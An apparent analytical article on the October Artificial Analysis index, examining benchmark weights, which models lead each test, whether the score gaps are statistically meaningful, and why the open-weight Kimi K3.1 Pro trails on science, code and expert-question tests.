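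The October version of the Artificial Analysis index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category for facts and expert questions. Artificial Analysis lists these weights and leaders:

| Test | Category | Weight | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
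| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt, hard problems | Science | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | General | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

On the whole index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Given the sizes of the tests, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about 2 points, so Opus 5.5 is reliably ahead of Gemini 4 Argon but not of Astra or Sol.

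Luck alone can produce six leaders on nine tests, so this result is not strong evidence of separate abilities. If ten models were equally good at everything, chance would divide nine first places among about six of them. Most of the leads that can be checked from the scores, such as Astra's on both science tests, are within measurement error.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are much harder to explain by luck. On HLE-Diamond it scored 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5, a gap of 1.3 logits, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it had the best score of any model. Opus 5.5's lead over it therefore differs between the two tests by at least 3.4 standard errors. Picking the most extreme of 36 pairs of tests calls for a stricter threshold of about 3.2 standard errors, which this difference still passes.

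A single ability could explain this only if scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 barely rose with general ability, but the benchmark clearly separates Opus 5.5 from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3.1 Pro must therefore be better at terminal tasks than its general level suggests, either because it is broadly skilled at such work or because it was trained on very similar tasks.

Hong found a 17-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work. This gap is also consistent with there being several abilities rather than one, since these two models had the highest general ECIs.

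### Where the open-weight gap lies

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, scored 46 on the October index. The best models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored higher than those two, with 36.

Multiplying the gap on each test by its weight shows how much that test contributes to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12-point deficit. Artificial Analysis gives no FrontierCode score for Kimi, but the best open-weight score on that test was 28%, so Kimi's can't be higher.

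| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in points | Contribution to the index gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 25 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 31 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 18 or more | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt, hard problems | 10% | 61% | 45% | 16 | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | | 2 at most |

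The first four tests make up half of the index and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. On the other half, which covers office work, terminal tasks and factual recall, Kimi K3.1 Pro was nearly level with Opus 5.5 overall, though it may have been well behind on some of those tests and ahead on others.

Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from expert questions, science tasks and code that a maintainer would accept. These tasks are mostly difficult and specialised. Two of the four tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, were less than three months old and were not in the old index. The old index included three tests that Artificial Analysis has since dropped: GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts).

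### Which explanations the data can tell apart

Replacing the tests in the index quadrupled the measured gap, so the choice of tests affects the result. It is less clear which version of the index is more accurate. The old one may have understated the real difference. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would narrow the gap on familiar tests. The new version may exaggerate the difference, because testers tend to adopt benchmarks on which models currently differ.

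Developers' priorities best explain the differences among the leading models. In the Claudiness article, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, every skill takes separate work, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them. Either world would produce a large first component.

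Claude's repeated strength in software engineering supports the contingent world, as does the GPT-6.2 models' improvement in science but not in coding. Neither is conclusive, because the scores show what a model is good at but not what its developer was trying to achieve. OpenAI may have worked just as hard on coding with less success. A better test would be a benchmark of some skill that no developer had trained for. If scores on it followed the general ECI closely, that would support the deep view. Such a test is hard to run because, as Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

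Another explanation is that models improve most on tasks that a program can check, because developers can train models on them automatically. The model tries many solutions, and the training process reinforces those that pass. Developers use this method heavily for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but other things changed in the same period, such as the amount of computation developers used.

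This explanation doesn't account for the open-weight gap. Programs check the results on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one and was 25 points behind Opus 5.5 on the other. Automatic checking may still make some subjects improve faster than others, but testing that would require scores on checkable and uncheckable tasks that were similarly difficult at first. The subject scales can't be used to test this because they all rise at the same overall pace.

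Model size could explain much of the gap on HLE-Diamond, since larger models can store more facts. It explains the near-tie on half of the index less well, because larger models did better almost everywhere in Kearns's data. The sizes of most leading models are secret, so outsiders can check this only indirectly, for example by comparing scores on the knowledge and reasoning halves of HLE-Diamond. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were much further behind on knowledge than on reasoning, size would be a more likely cause. But Artificial Analysis' announcement gives separate scores only for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

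Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) would also produce an uneven profile. The weaker model would nearly match the stronger one on tasks that resemble the outputs it learned from, such as common terminal jobs, and fall behind on rare facts and new kinds of scientific work. But training directly on terminal tasks would produce the same pattern, so total scores can't distinguish the two causes.

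Wrong answers might show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro was distilled from Claude. Two models that learn independently will often make different mistakes, whereas a distilled model may copy its teacher's. Kimi got about 630 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions wrong and Claude Opus 5.5 about 320, so there are enough errors to compare. Distillation would become more likely if Kimi gave the same wrong answers as Opus 5.5 far more often than other models of Kimi's accuracy did. Shared training data can also cause shared mistakes, so the comparison would have to include models whose developers are known not to have used Claude's outputs.
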